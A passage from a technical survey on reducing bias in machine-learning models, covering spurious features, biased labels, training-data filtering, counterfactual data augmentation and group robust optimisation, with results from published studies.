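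These experiments used small models and few labelled examples. In a third experiment, on pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between the two models shrank as the researchers added training data. Inductive bias should therefore matter most where examples are scarce. Examples of one group can be scarce even in a large dataset, such as a collection of biographies that includes few male nurses.

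### Recovering the lost accuracy with unlabelled data

Khani and Liang found that a technique called robust self-training can recover much of the loss. It has three steps:

1. Train a model that uses the spurious feature.
2. Let this model label a large set of unlabelled examples.
3. Train a new model, without the spurious feature, on the original examples and the newly labelled ones.

In the example with coding and writing, suppose a = 2 and the unlabelled data include a person with z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1. This person has s = 2, so the model with s predicts a performance of 2. The new model must match both this prediction and the original example, which is only possible with weights of 2 for coding and 2 for writing. It therefore learns the correct rule without using s.

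On CelebA, the new model's average accuracy was 83.2%, which recovers most of the lost percentage point. Its accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick was 58.7%, which keeps nearly all of the gain. On the toxic comments, accuracy rose only from 89.0% to 89.6%, as would be expected if some of the loss came from missing evidence.

The technique also copies the first model's mistakes. If a = −1, the first model labels the same person −1, and the new model learns a weight of −1 for writing, which is worse than ignoring writing. In the linear theory, the two models make exactly the same prediction for every person, as long as s keeps its usual relationship with the core features. A hiring model trained this way could pass a test that changes only the applicant's gender and still rank real applicants as before. The new model did not copy the first so exactly on CelebA, but a developer would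 still need to check its decisions as well as its response to the removed feature.

### When the world shifts

Removal is more likely to help if the spurious feature no longer correlates with the answer once the model is in use. In the coding and writing example, suppose s becomes +1 or −1 at random, with equal probability. For a person with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, whose performance is 2, the model with s predicts either 2 or 0, so its mean squared error is 2. A model trained without s always predicts 2 for this person, so its error is zero.

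A developer who cannot retrain the model could average its predictions over the possible values of s. The prediction would then always be 1, with an error of 1. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proves that this averaging lowers the squared error of any model that relies on the spurious feature, as long as the feature adds no information about the answer beyond the core features when the model is in use. As the example shows, retraining can reduce the error further because it also corrects the weights on the core features.

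How much removing an association helps depends on how strong it was in training. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared removal methods on test images in which the training correlation was reversed. On a set of altered handwritten digits, the methods did not help substantially when up to 85% of the training images with the spurious feature had the positive label. At 95%, most of them improved a standard measure of accuracy by about 5 to 10 points. The results on chest X-rays were less consistent.

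Leaving a spurious feature in place can also damage the core features. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that when image networks learn a spurious feature, their deeper layers partly lose the core features. A fair comparison between removing a spurious feature and keeping it therefore counts the damage from both.

### When the labels are biased

So far, accuracy has meant agreement with the recorded answers, but those answers may be wrong. Suppose the lender's records show that 60% of group A and 20% of group B were good borrowers, when the true figure is 60% for both. A prejudiced loan officer labelled the other good borrowers in group B "bad". A model that approves exactly the good borrowers in both groups will disagree with the records for 40% of group B. This is the minimum error that Zhao and Gordon's bound allows, but each of these disagreements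 corrects a false label.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, simulated this situation with COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida. They treated recorded reoffending as the truth, selected a sample in which it was equally common in both groups, and then corrupted some of the labels to disadvantage one group. The fairer models were less accurate when scored against the corrupted labels, but more accurate when scored against the original ones.

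The result depends on the assumption that the groups do not really differ. When Wick and colleagues used the COMPAS data without equalising the groups, enforcing equal rates lowered accuracy with little label bias and raised it only with heavy bias. When the training sample had too few positive examples from one group, two methods that enforced equal rates using statistics from that sample over-corrected and became unfair to the other group. A method that enforced equal rates on a representative set of unlabelled examples avoided this.

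*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves a related result for a different rule, which requires equal true positive rates: the model must recognise the same share of qualified people in each group. Suppose the best possible model would accept 90 people from group B, of whom 60 would do well and 30 would not. If two thirds of the successes are missing from the training data, 20 successes and 30 failures remain. Ordinary training then produces a model that rejects these people, and perhaps everyone in group B.

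The rule prevents this because a model that rejected everyone in group B would have to reject everyone in group A too, which would cause many errors on the larger group. The bias also leaves the true positive rate intact if the missing successes are a random selection, because the remaining ones still show what share of qualified people a model would recognise. Blum and Stangl prove that, with unlimited data, the most accurate model that obeys the rule on the biased data is also the best model for the real population. For example, this holds for any amount of this bias if group B is at most a third of the population and the best model is wrong less than a quarter of the time.

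Requiring equal approval rates does not give the same guarantee. If half of group B is qualified but half of the qualified people are missing from the data, only a third of group B's examples are positive. The best model would approve a third of those examples and half of group A, which violates the equal-rates rule. The proof for equal true positive rates also has strict conditions, including that the two groups have the same true base rate and that the model is equally accurate for both. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the proof to any data distribution in which the most accurate model is already fair and is robust in a sense the paper defines.

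The methods also differ in the kind of bias they can correct. *How to be fair?* (2024), which re-examined the work of Wick and colleagues, found that reweighting the training examples corrected for a skewed sample but not for biased labels. A developer therefore has to know whether the sample is skewed or the labels are biased before choosing a method.

The recorded labels alone cannot show whether rates of 60% for one group and 20% for another reflect a real difference or a loan officer's prejudice. Equal approval rates would reduce true accuracy in the first case and could raise it in the second. Outside evidence can sometimes settle the matter. *ABCFair* (2024) used a dataset on school performance that has both biased and unbiased labels. Models trained on the biased labels seemed to lose accuracy as they became fairer, but when the same models were scored against the unbiased labels,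 accuracy rose with fairness.

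## Filtering the training data

Developers can keep a model from learning some unwanted associations by deleting objectionable material from its data before training. They do this routinely, mostly to keep out pornography, abuse and dangerous technical information. Filtering works well for some of these purposes but is much less effective against stereotypes. It can even give a model new biases, because filters delete material about some groups at higher rates than others.

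### How filters work

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which excludes any document containing a listed word. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines the blocklist behind C4, a dataset of web pages from 2019 used to train several early language models. The makers of C4 deleted every page that contained a word from a list meant to keep obscenities out of a search engine's suggestions. This removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, presumably because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word.

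A classifier filter can take context into account. The classifier is a model trained on examples that people have labelled. It gives each document a score between 0 and 1, and the developer deletes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. Many researchers use Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments. It estimates how likely people are to find a text toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion.

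A lower threshold catches more toxic documents but also deletes more harmless ones. Because harmless documents are much more common, they can make up most of what a filter deletes. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 documents are toxic, and a filter catches 95 of them but also flags 4% of the other 9,900. It deletes 491 documents, 396 of them harmless.

### Why deleting documents barely changes an association

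Filters assess documents one at a time, but associations come from patterns across the whole dataset. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 sentences about nurses, of which 900 use "she" and 100 use "he". A filter deletes 100 openly sexist sentences, all of which use "she". Of the 900 sentences left, 800 still use "she", so the share has fallen only from 90% to 89%. A model trained on the filtered data may be less likely to write openly sexist sentences, but it will associate nurses with women almost as strongly as if nothing had been deleted.

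The effect of any filter on the balance between two groups depends on how much of each group's text it keeps:

new ratio = old ratio × (share of "she" sentences kept ÷ share of "he" sentences kept)

In the example, the ratio of "she" to "he" sentences starts at 9 to 1. The filter deletes 100 of the 900 "she" sentences and none of the "he" sentences, so the ratio falls to 8 to 1. To reach 1 to 1 without deleting any "he" sentences, it would have to delete 800 "she" sentences, including hundreds as ordinary as "the nurse said she would be back at noon". That would remove 80% of the text about nurses and make women rarer in the dataset as a whole.

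C4 still contained such an association after its makers had applied the blocklist. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned an ethnic group, and found that 73.2% were positive for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab". They also tested a question-answering model based on T5, which had been trained on C4, with questions such as whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was a bad driver. The model's answers favoured "Jewish" and disfavoured "Arab". The word counts show that a dataset can pass a filter for offensive words and still describe one group more favourably than another, though the results do not prove that C4 caused the model's bias.

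The gap also varied by source. It was 4.5 percentage points in *New York Times* articles, and there was none in Al Jazeera articles. Choosing sources might therefore change an association more than deleting offensive pages would, although Dodge and colleagues doubt that a developer could control many biases at once this way.

### Whose text filters remove

The same formula shows how a filter can create an unintended bias. Dodge and colleagues estimated the dialect of each document using a model built from 60 million tweets and US census data. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The formula gives a 38% cut in the ratio of African American to White-aligned documents. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4. Language models already associate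 the dialect with negative traits, and deleting ordinary writing in it seems unlikely to weaken that association.

The blocklist was also especially likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Most contained the offensive or sexual material that the blocklist was meant to remove, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" did not. Some of these harmless documents were about same-sex marriage.

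More recent work suggests that the problem persists. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters on sentences from a 2024 copy of the web and analysed only the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged. Within this set, a list of sexual terms used to filter C4 flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These percentages would be much lower among all sentences. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged a slightly larger share of the sentences that mentioned cisgender people.

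Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so this figure may overstate how often filters are wrong in general. They did not train a model on the filtered text, so the audit measures the filters' bias but not its effect on a model.

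### What happens to the models

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, reduced GPT-2's toxicity after pretraining and measured the model's perplexity on harmless tweets. Their methods depend on the same kind of labelled comments as a classifier filter. One method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim". With another, perplexity on African American English was about three times as high as on White-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting.

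Xu and colleagues attribute this to the toxicity labels. Annotators who do not know African American English often mistake it for abuse, so the dialect becomes spuriously correlated with toxicity, as words like "Muslim" can. A model trained to avoid toxicity then also learns to avoid the dialect and those words.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found similar damage when they filtered the pretraining data. They scored documents in C4 for toxicity with Perspective API, deleted those above different thresholds, and trained language models with 1.4 billion parameters on the rest. They then gave each model toxic prompts, generated 25 continuations per prompt, and counted the prompts with at least one continuation that scored above 0.5 for toxicity. The last two columns of the table show the loss on documents with low and high toxicity scores.

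| Threshold | Documents kept | Toxic prompts with a toxic continuation | Loss on least toxic text | Loss on most toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 87% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The mildest filter reduced toxicity considerably and barely affected the loss on harmless text. With the strictest filter, the model predicted text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

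Filtering also worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more on the sentences about women. It also raised the loss more on African American English than on White-aligned English, and more on text about Hispanic Americans than on text about European Americans.

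Differences in loss can greatly understate a bias. Welbl and colleagues prove this for filters that reject some of a model's outputs. If the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens can rise by at most −ln(ε)/n. For example, if a filter rejects 99% of the model's texts about female actors, each 100 tokens long, the loss on those texts rises by at most 4.6/100 = 0.046 per token, even though the subject has almost disappeared from the output.

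Automatic toxicity scores can also be wrong. Perspective API rated some outputs of the most heavily detoxified models as probably toxic, but people who read those outputs judged most of them harmless. For the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A developer who kept tightening the filter to lower these scores might mostly be deleting harmless text about gay people.

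### Less toxic output, worse recognition

A model that moderates comments has to recognise abuse, which is harder if its training data contained little of it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off with models of 1.5 billion parameters, again using C4 and Perspective API. They started from a version of C4 without the blocklist, so they could compare the blocklist with the classifier. They also tried an inverse filter, which deletes the *least* toxic documents. The table shows changes relative to the model trained on all the data.

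| Filter | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Blocklist | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | Not reported |

The classifier at a threshold of 0.7 reduced toxic output almost as much as the blocklist, while deleting a third less data. But every filter that made the output less toxic also made the model worse at recognising toxicity, even after fine-tuning for that task. On the hardest of the four recognition tests, the strictest filter lowered the score from 84.2 to 75.6.

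The questions in the last column had nothing to do with toxicity. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the models may have done worse on them simply because they had less training data. The kind of text deleted probably mattered too, since documents with high toxicity scores were on average longer and better written than the rest, and books contained both the most profanity and some of the best prose. By contrast, a filter that deleted the 9% of C4 with the lowest *quality* scores improved question answering by 2.5%, but the resulting model produced more toxic text.

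### An image filter that made women rarer

In 2022, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reported that filtering out one kind of content had strengthened a stereotype about another. OpenAI wanted to remove violent and sexual pictures from the hundreds of millions of captioned images used to train its image generator, DALL·E 2. It trained classifiers on a few hundred labelled examples of each category, then had people label more images that were hard to classify. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all the violent and sexual images, because making a model forget something is much harder than teaching it something new later. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's rules.

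To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier generator. Given the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on unfiltered data produced more men than women, and the version trained on filtered data produced almost only men. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%, which may explain the difference. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* gives the same two explanations for a later model.

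OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving the remaining images different weights in training. In its example, a filter deletes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs from a dataset that is half cats and half dogs, so two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Counting the training loss on each dog picture twice restores the balance.

To do this without listing every affected category, OpenAI trained another classifier on equal samples of the unfiltered and filtered datasets to predict which one an image came from. If the predicted probability of "unfiltered" is p, the image gets a weight of p/(1 − p). In the example, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data, so p for a dog is 0.6 and its weight is 1.5. The weight for a cat is 0.75. The classifier has to be fairly crude, because if it learned exactly which images the filter would delete, every surviving image would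 get the same weight, whether it showed a dog or a cat.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within 1% of their original values. This repaired the damage from the filter, but OpenAI did not try here to correct the bias in the original data.

### When toxic data makes a model easier to detoxify

Most of these experiments focus on a model's behaviour straight after pretraining, but developers now train models extensively after that stage. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that some toxic text in pretraining can make toxicity easier to remove later. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4, plus added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. These posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data, depending on the model.

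Li and colleagues' explanation is that if a model has seen little toxic text, the direction that represents toxicity inside the model may overlap with the directions for unrelated concepts. They measure this overlap as the largest absolute dot product between the toxicity direction and any other, with every direction scaled to length 1. If the overlap with informal language is 0.8, pushing a representation one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from informality. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is a quarter as large. In a tiny artificial model, the overlap for a rare pattern shrank as the researchers added examples of it. In the language models, linear probes detected toxicity slightly more accurately after training with 4chan data.

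The researchers then compared several ways of reducing toxicity, including steering, which shifts the model's representations away from the toxicity direction as it generates text. The table shows the loss on ordinary web text and the toxicity, from 0 to 100, for prompts that include attacks on 13 demographic groups.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
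|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, but with treatment it was less toxic in every case. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its language ability suffered less. Steering helped most when about 10% of the data came from 4chan, and helped less above that. Li and colleagues warn that the best proportion will differ for other models. Their toxicity scores come from Perspective API, which may give a low score to a politely worded stereotype.

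### Why narrow knowledge is an easier target

Filtering can work very well when the unwanted material is confined to one subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used another language model to extract technical terms from 24,453 relevant papers, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. In one version, they deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data. In another, a classifier checked flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Over 90% of documents passed the word search, so running the classifier on the rest took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

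The resulting models had 6.9 billion parameters. They did no better than chance on one version of a test of the unwanted knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps of further training on it, more than ten times as many steps as models given other safeguards after pretraining.

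O'Brien and colleagues contrast this with attempts to filter out toxicity, which have sometimes left models easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. They suggest the results differ because knowledge of a laboratory technique is precise and comes from few documents, so a model that never sees them cannot easily work it out. A tendency to be abusive requires no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from many sources.

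By this reasoning, stereotypes should be among the hardest targets. Technical papers about viruses contain distinctive words, but a sentence that calls a nurse "she" looks ordinary, and it also teaches the model about hospitals, shifts and grammar. Welbl and colleagues note that their toxicity measure does not cover biases that appear only across many samples. None of the text-filtering experiments described here tested whether filtering weakened links such as the one between "nurse" and "she", so the case against using it for this purpose rests mainly on the arithmetic and on what remained in C4.

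*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied another widespread pattern in text, discussions of AI, and how their presence in the training data affects a model's own behaviour. Adding synthetic documents with positive examples worked nearly as well alone as in combination with filtering out the existing discussions. The gain from filtering was too small to justify its complexity and the risk of losing useful data. For the 1,000 sentences about nurses, a developer could similarly add a copy of each one with the pronoun swapped. This would bring the share of "she" to 50% without deleting anything.

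## Balancing the training data by swapping identities and reweighting groups

In the example of the 1,000 sentences about nurses, adding the swapped copies turns 900 uses of "she" and 100 of "he" into 1,000 of each. A developer could also leave the text alone and count each "he" sentence nine times in the training loss. Both methods remove the correlation between "nurse" and "she" from the training signal. Swapping works only if the new sentences make sense, and reweighting requires a record of which group each example belongs to.

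### How identity swapping works

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, named the swapping method counterfactual data augmentation. Their program copies each training example and replaces every word that appears in a list of pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress", with its partner. The copy keeps the original's correct answer. For a biography of a female nurse, the program adds a copy about a male nurse, and the answer for both is "nurse".

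The developer does not need a list of stereotypes, because one pass through the data balances "nurse", "surgeon" and every other occupation. If a word with no partner appears *a* times with "she" and *b* times with "he", it appears *a* + *b* times with each after augmentation. Augmentation preserves definitional links because it swaps both words together. For example, a sentence linking "grandmother" with "she" gains a copy linking "grandfather" with "he", and "grandmother" still never appears with "he".

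Lu and colleagues tested the method on programs that work out which words in a text refer to the same person. In "The doctor ran because he is late", the program should link "doctor" with "he". They replaced "he" with "she", measured how much the strength of the link changed, and averaged the size of the change over many occupations. They also compared swapping with an older method that removes the gender direction from word vectors. Accuracy in the table is an F1 score, which counts both missed links and false ones.

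| Treatment | Accuracy | Occupation bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 3.00 |
| Gender direction removed from word vectors | 67.1 | 2.03 |
| Identity swapping | 67.4 | 1.03 |
| Both | 67.1 | 0.51 |

Swapping removed about two thirds of the bias without reducing accuracy. It did about as well on a second program, but also removing the gender direction after training over-corrected the bias. That program went from favouring men by 2.74 on average to favouring women by 2.03, and its accuracy fell by three points.

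The test suits the method because its sentences differ by the same kind of swap that produced the extra training data. In the comparison by Meade and colleagues, however, counterfactual augmentation slightly raised GPT-2's stereotype score and worsened its language ability.

### Names

Lu and colleagues' program leaves gendered words unchanged when they refer to a named person, because swapping the pronouns in a sentence about Queen Elizabeth would produce nonsense. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues point out in *It's All in the Name* (2019) that this can strengthen a stereotype. A sentence about a powerful executive called Tom stays the same in the copy, so the data now pair "he" with "executive" twice.

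Suppose half of the 900 "she" sentences and half of the 100 "he" sentences name the nurse. The program copies every sentence but swaps the pronoun only in the 500 copies that don't name the nurse. The originals and copies together contain 1,400 sentences with "she" and 600 with "he", so the share of "she" falls from 90% to 70%, rather than to the 50% that swapping every copy would give.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues therefore swap the names too. They took the 2,500 most common male and female first names from US social security records and paired each male name with a female name that is about as common and about as specific to its gender. Without the match on gender specificity, a program might pair "John" with "Taylor", a name many men also have, and would often replace one man with another. Without the match on frequency, it might pair "James" with a rare name such as "Sybil", which would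 then appear almost entirely in contexts written about men and become a new marker of them.

They also stopped duplicating the text, because duplication gives almost every word an even count and leaves no word that occurs exactly once, which does not happen in natural writing. Instead, their program has a 50% chance of replacing each document with its swapped version, so the nurse corpus would keep its 1,000 sentences and have roughly 500 of each pronoun.

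To see how much gender information remained, the researchers trained word vectors on the treated text and took the 1,000 words that had leaned most strongly towards one gender in the untreated vectors. They clustered these words by their new vectors and measured how closely the clusters matched the words' original gender lean. Swapping names reduced this match by 58% on a corpus of news articles and 39% on Wikipedia. Removing the gender direction from the vectors, even using the same names, reduced it by only 11% and 1% respectively.

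The association was weaker but still easy to find. In the Wikipedia vectors, a classifier trained on 1,000 of the most gendered words identified the original gender lean of 88.9% of another 4,000. On the word embedding association test, the effect size in the news vectors fell from 1.32 to −0.19 for mathematics and the arts, but only from 1.74 to 1.45 for careers and families. Hall Maudslay and colleagues add that some of the remaining association may be legitimate. "Engineer" and "car" both lean male, but they would probably be close together even without gender stereotypes.

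Swapping barely changed the vectors' agreement with human ratings of word similarity, and it made them better at legitimate gender analogies, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". Removing the gender direction made vectors much worse at these analogies, with an error rate of at least 27.1% on the news corpus, compared with 9.3% for untreated vectors.

### Grammar, nonsense and false facts

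Swapping words from a list ignores context. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, applied the name-swapping method to real biographies and found that it turned a woman with a Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy into a man with a "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". The list also lacked "herself", so when the method changed a programmer's name from Laura to Anthony, the text still said that Anthony taught "herself" to code.

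Swapping gender in other languages takes more than a word list. The Spanish for "the nurse is tired" is "la enfermera está cansada" if the nurse is a woman and "el enfermero está cansado" if he is a man, so three of the four words change. Zmigrod and colleagues (2019) developed a method for such languages that analyses each sentence's grammar to make the other words agree with the swapped one. Tokpo and Calders note that the method still produces ungrammatical English and cannot handle names.

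Their own solution was to train a language model to write the swapped text. They first ran the word-list method, then used one model to find words that looked out of place and another to replace them. A third model discarded any text whose gender had not changed. They then trained the language model on the corrected pairs.

They compared the methods on a simplified version of the *Bias in Bios* task with two classes of job, after exaggerating the gender imbalance to make any improvement easier to see. The gap in true positive rates between men and women was 10.5 percentage points with the original data, 4.5 with the word list and names, and 4.3 with the generator. Better grammar therefore made almost no difference to this classifier, presumably because it can learn that nurses may be men even from a sentence that mentions a nonsensical degree. The generator also made mistakes, such as changing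 one nurse's bachelor's degree to a master's.

Swapping gendered words can do more harm when the resulting sentences are fluent but false. "She gave birth to her second child" becomes "He gave birth to his second child". "Pregnant" has no counterpart in the list of words to swap, so after augmentation it appears as often with "he" as with "she". "Most nurses are women" gains the copy "most nurses are men". This is a problem for a language model that has to answer questions about medicine or the workforce, though not for a classifier that only sorts biographies by profession. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested their models on such facts.

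Some problems come from the pairs themselves. Hall Maudslay and colleagues observe that pairing "manager" with "manageress" treats "manager" as a male word, although it has become neutral. Any list of pairs also leaves out people who are neither men nor women.

### Writing counterfactuals from edited representations

A biography can reveal gender through many small wording choices that nobody would think to list. In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) tried to change all of these at once by editing the text's representation. They first shifted the representations of men's biographies so that their average and spread matched those of women's biographies. An inversion model then turned each shifted representation back into text by guessing a text, encoding the guess, comparing the encoding with the target representation, and revising the guess.

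People who read the altered biographies usually identified the intended gender. They judged 86% of the biographies changed from male to female to be about women, compared with 10% of the originals.

The researchers then added the new biographies to the *Bias in Bios* training data and trained classifiers to predict 28 professions. The gap in the table is the root mean square of the differences in true positive rate between men and women, an average that gives more weight to professions with larger differences.

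| Training data | Accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 86.4% | 14.3 points |
| Originals with gender words deleted | 85.3% | 11.2 points |
| Originals plus copies with gender erased | 86.6% | 13.0 points |
| Originals plus copies with gender changed | 86.1% | 12.1 points |
| Originals plus copies with gender changed and exaggerated | 85.8% | 10.6 points |

Avitan and colleagues made the exaggerated copies by pushing the representations further towards the other gender. These copies reduced the gap by about a quarter and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, which is slightly better on both measures than the much simpler method of deleting the gender words. The other two kinds of copy preserved accuracy better but left a larger gap than deletion did. The researchers did not include ordinary word swapping in the comparison.

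The new texts also contain stereotypes. One original describes a Florida lawyer called Barry Wax. In the exaggerated female version, "Ms. Barry" practises family law and handles child custody. Female versions of doctors' biographies often replaced "Dr." with "Ms", and male versions of women's biographies used "developer" more often. These copies may still help a profession classifier, because a lawyer described in stereotypically feminine terms is still correctly labelled as a lawyer. But in the training data of a model that writes text, they would add examples of the stereotypes the developer wants to remove.

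### Edits that change the right answer

Identity swapping changes the sensitive attribute and keeps the answer, to teach a model that the attribute does not matter. Kaushik and colleagues (2020) instead paid people to make the smallest edit that would change the right answer. In a female nurse's biography, for example, an editor might replace the description of her work with a surgeon's and keep the pronoun. "She" then appears once with each answer, so it no longer helps the model choose between them.

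Kaushik and colleagues applied this to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example in which the first sentence describes a lady whose two children are eating pizza. The second sentence says that the children are eating something, which follows from the first. If the editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence, it contradicts the first.

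The method is expensive, so the fair comparison is with the same amount of ordinary data. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, made that comparison. They trained the language model RoBERTa on three sets of sentence pairs:

- 1,700 original examples
- 8,300 examples, made up of those 1,700 and edited versions of them
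- 8,300 ordinary examples from the same source, with no edits

Models trained on the edited data did better on sentences from a wider range of texts than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than models trained on the 8,300 ordinary examples. A likely reason is that edited sentences repeat most of the originals' wording. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

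The edits hurt performance on one test, which added the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence of every pair to catch models that treat negative words as a sign of contradiction. The model trained on edited data did worse than both of the others, including the one trained on a fifth as much data.

Joshi and He explain how a well-made edit can teach a model to ignore a useful feature. In the pizza example, the verb and the number of children are both core features, since changing either one can change the answer. But the editor changed only the verb. The number is "two" in both versions, while the answer is "follows" in one and "contradicts" in the other, so the number looks as uninformative as a spurious feature. A model trained on this pair alone will rely on the verb and ignore the number. It will then wrongly predict that "three children are eating something"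 follows from a sentence about two. Joshi and He prove that a simple linear model can do worse with edits than without them if the edits cover too few of the core features.

They also tested this on RoBERTa. They sorted Kaushik and colleagues' edits by type and trained a model on each of the three most common types, with 700 original examples and 700 edited ones. The table shows the accuracy of two of these models and of one trained on a similar number of ordinary examples.

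| Training data | Tested on insertions | Tested on word replacements | Tested on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Edits that insert words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Edits that replace words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

Each kind of edit improved accuracy on examples of the same kind and reduced it on the other kinds shown here. When Joshi and He mixed more kinds of edit while keeping the amount of data fixed, the model generalised better to new texts. Adding more edited data of the existing kinds helped much less, and beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary data gave better results.

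In trying to remove spurious features, the editors had also strengthened one. Among examples with a negative word in the second sentence, contradictions were even more common in the edited data than in the originals. On examples where a negative word did not signal a contradiction, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary data and 55.7% after training on edited data. The stronger association probably also explains Huang and colleagues' result on negation.

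If a lack of variety is the problem, language models might help by writing more varied examples than paid editors do. In *CATFOOD*, Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) used six language models to write new questions and answers for a smaller model that finds answers in a passage. On six datasets from other sources, the extra data raised the smaller model's score by an average of 1.9 to 4.2 points, depending on which language model wrote it. An earlier method that stayed closer to the original questions raised it by 2.9 points. However, Sachdeva and colleagues added tens of thousands of examples and did not compare them with the same number of ordinary ones, so they do not answer Huang and colleagues' objection.

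### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Reweighting avoids the problem of writing plausible new examples. The simplest version gives each group a fixed weight. But a group that is easy to learn may need less weight than its size suggests, and a difficult one may need more. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead concentrates on whichever group the model is currently doing worst on:

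ordinary training: minimise the average loss over all examples

group DRO: minimise the largest of the groups' average losses

Suppose 95% of the examples are in one group and 5% in another. Model A has an average loss of 0.1 on the large group and 2.0 on the small one, and model B has 0.3 and 0.5. The average loss over all examples is 0.195 for A and 0.31 for B, so ordinary training selects A. Group DRO uses the worst group loss, which is 2.0 for A and 0.5 for B, so it selects B.

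Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested group DRO on three tasks. The first was to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in Waterbirds, a dataset they created by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, which is now a standard test of spurious features. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. The second was to recognise blond hair in the CelebA photographs, where blond men are rare. The third was natural language inference, with negative words as the spurious feature. For each task, the researchers made one group for every combination of right answer and spurious feature, which gives four groups for the birds.

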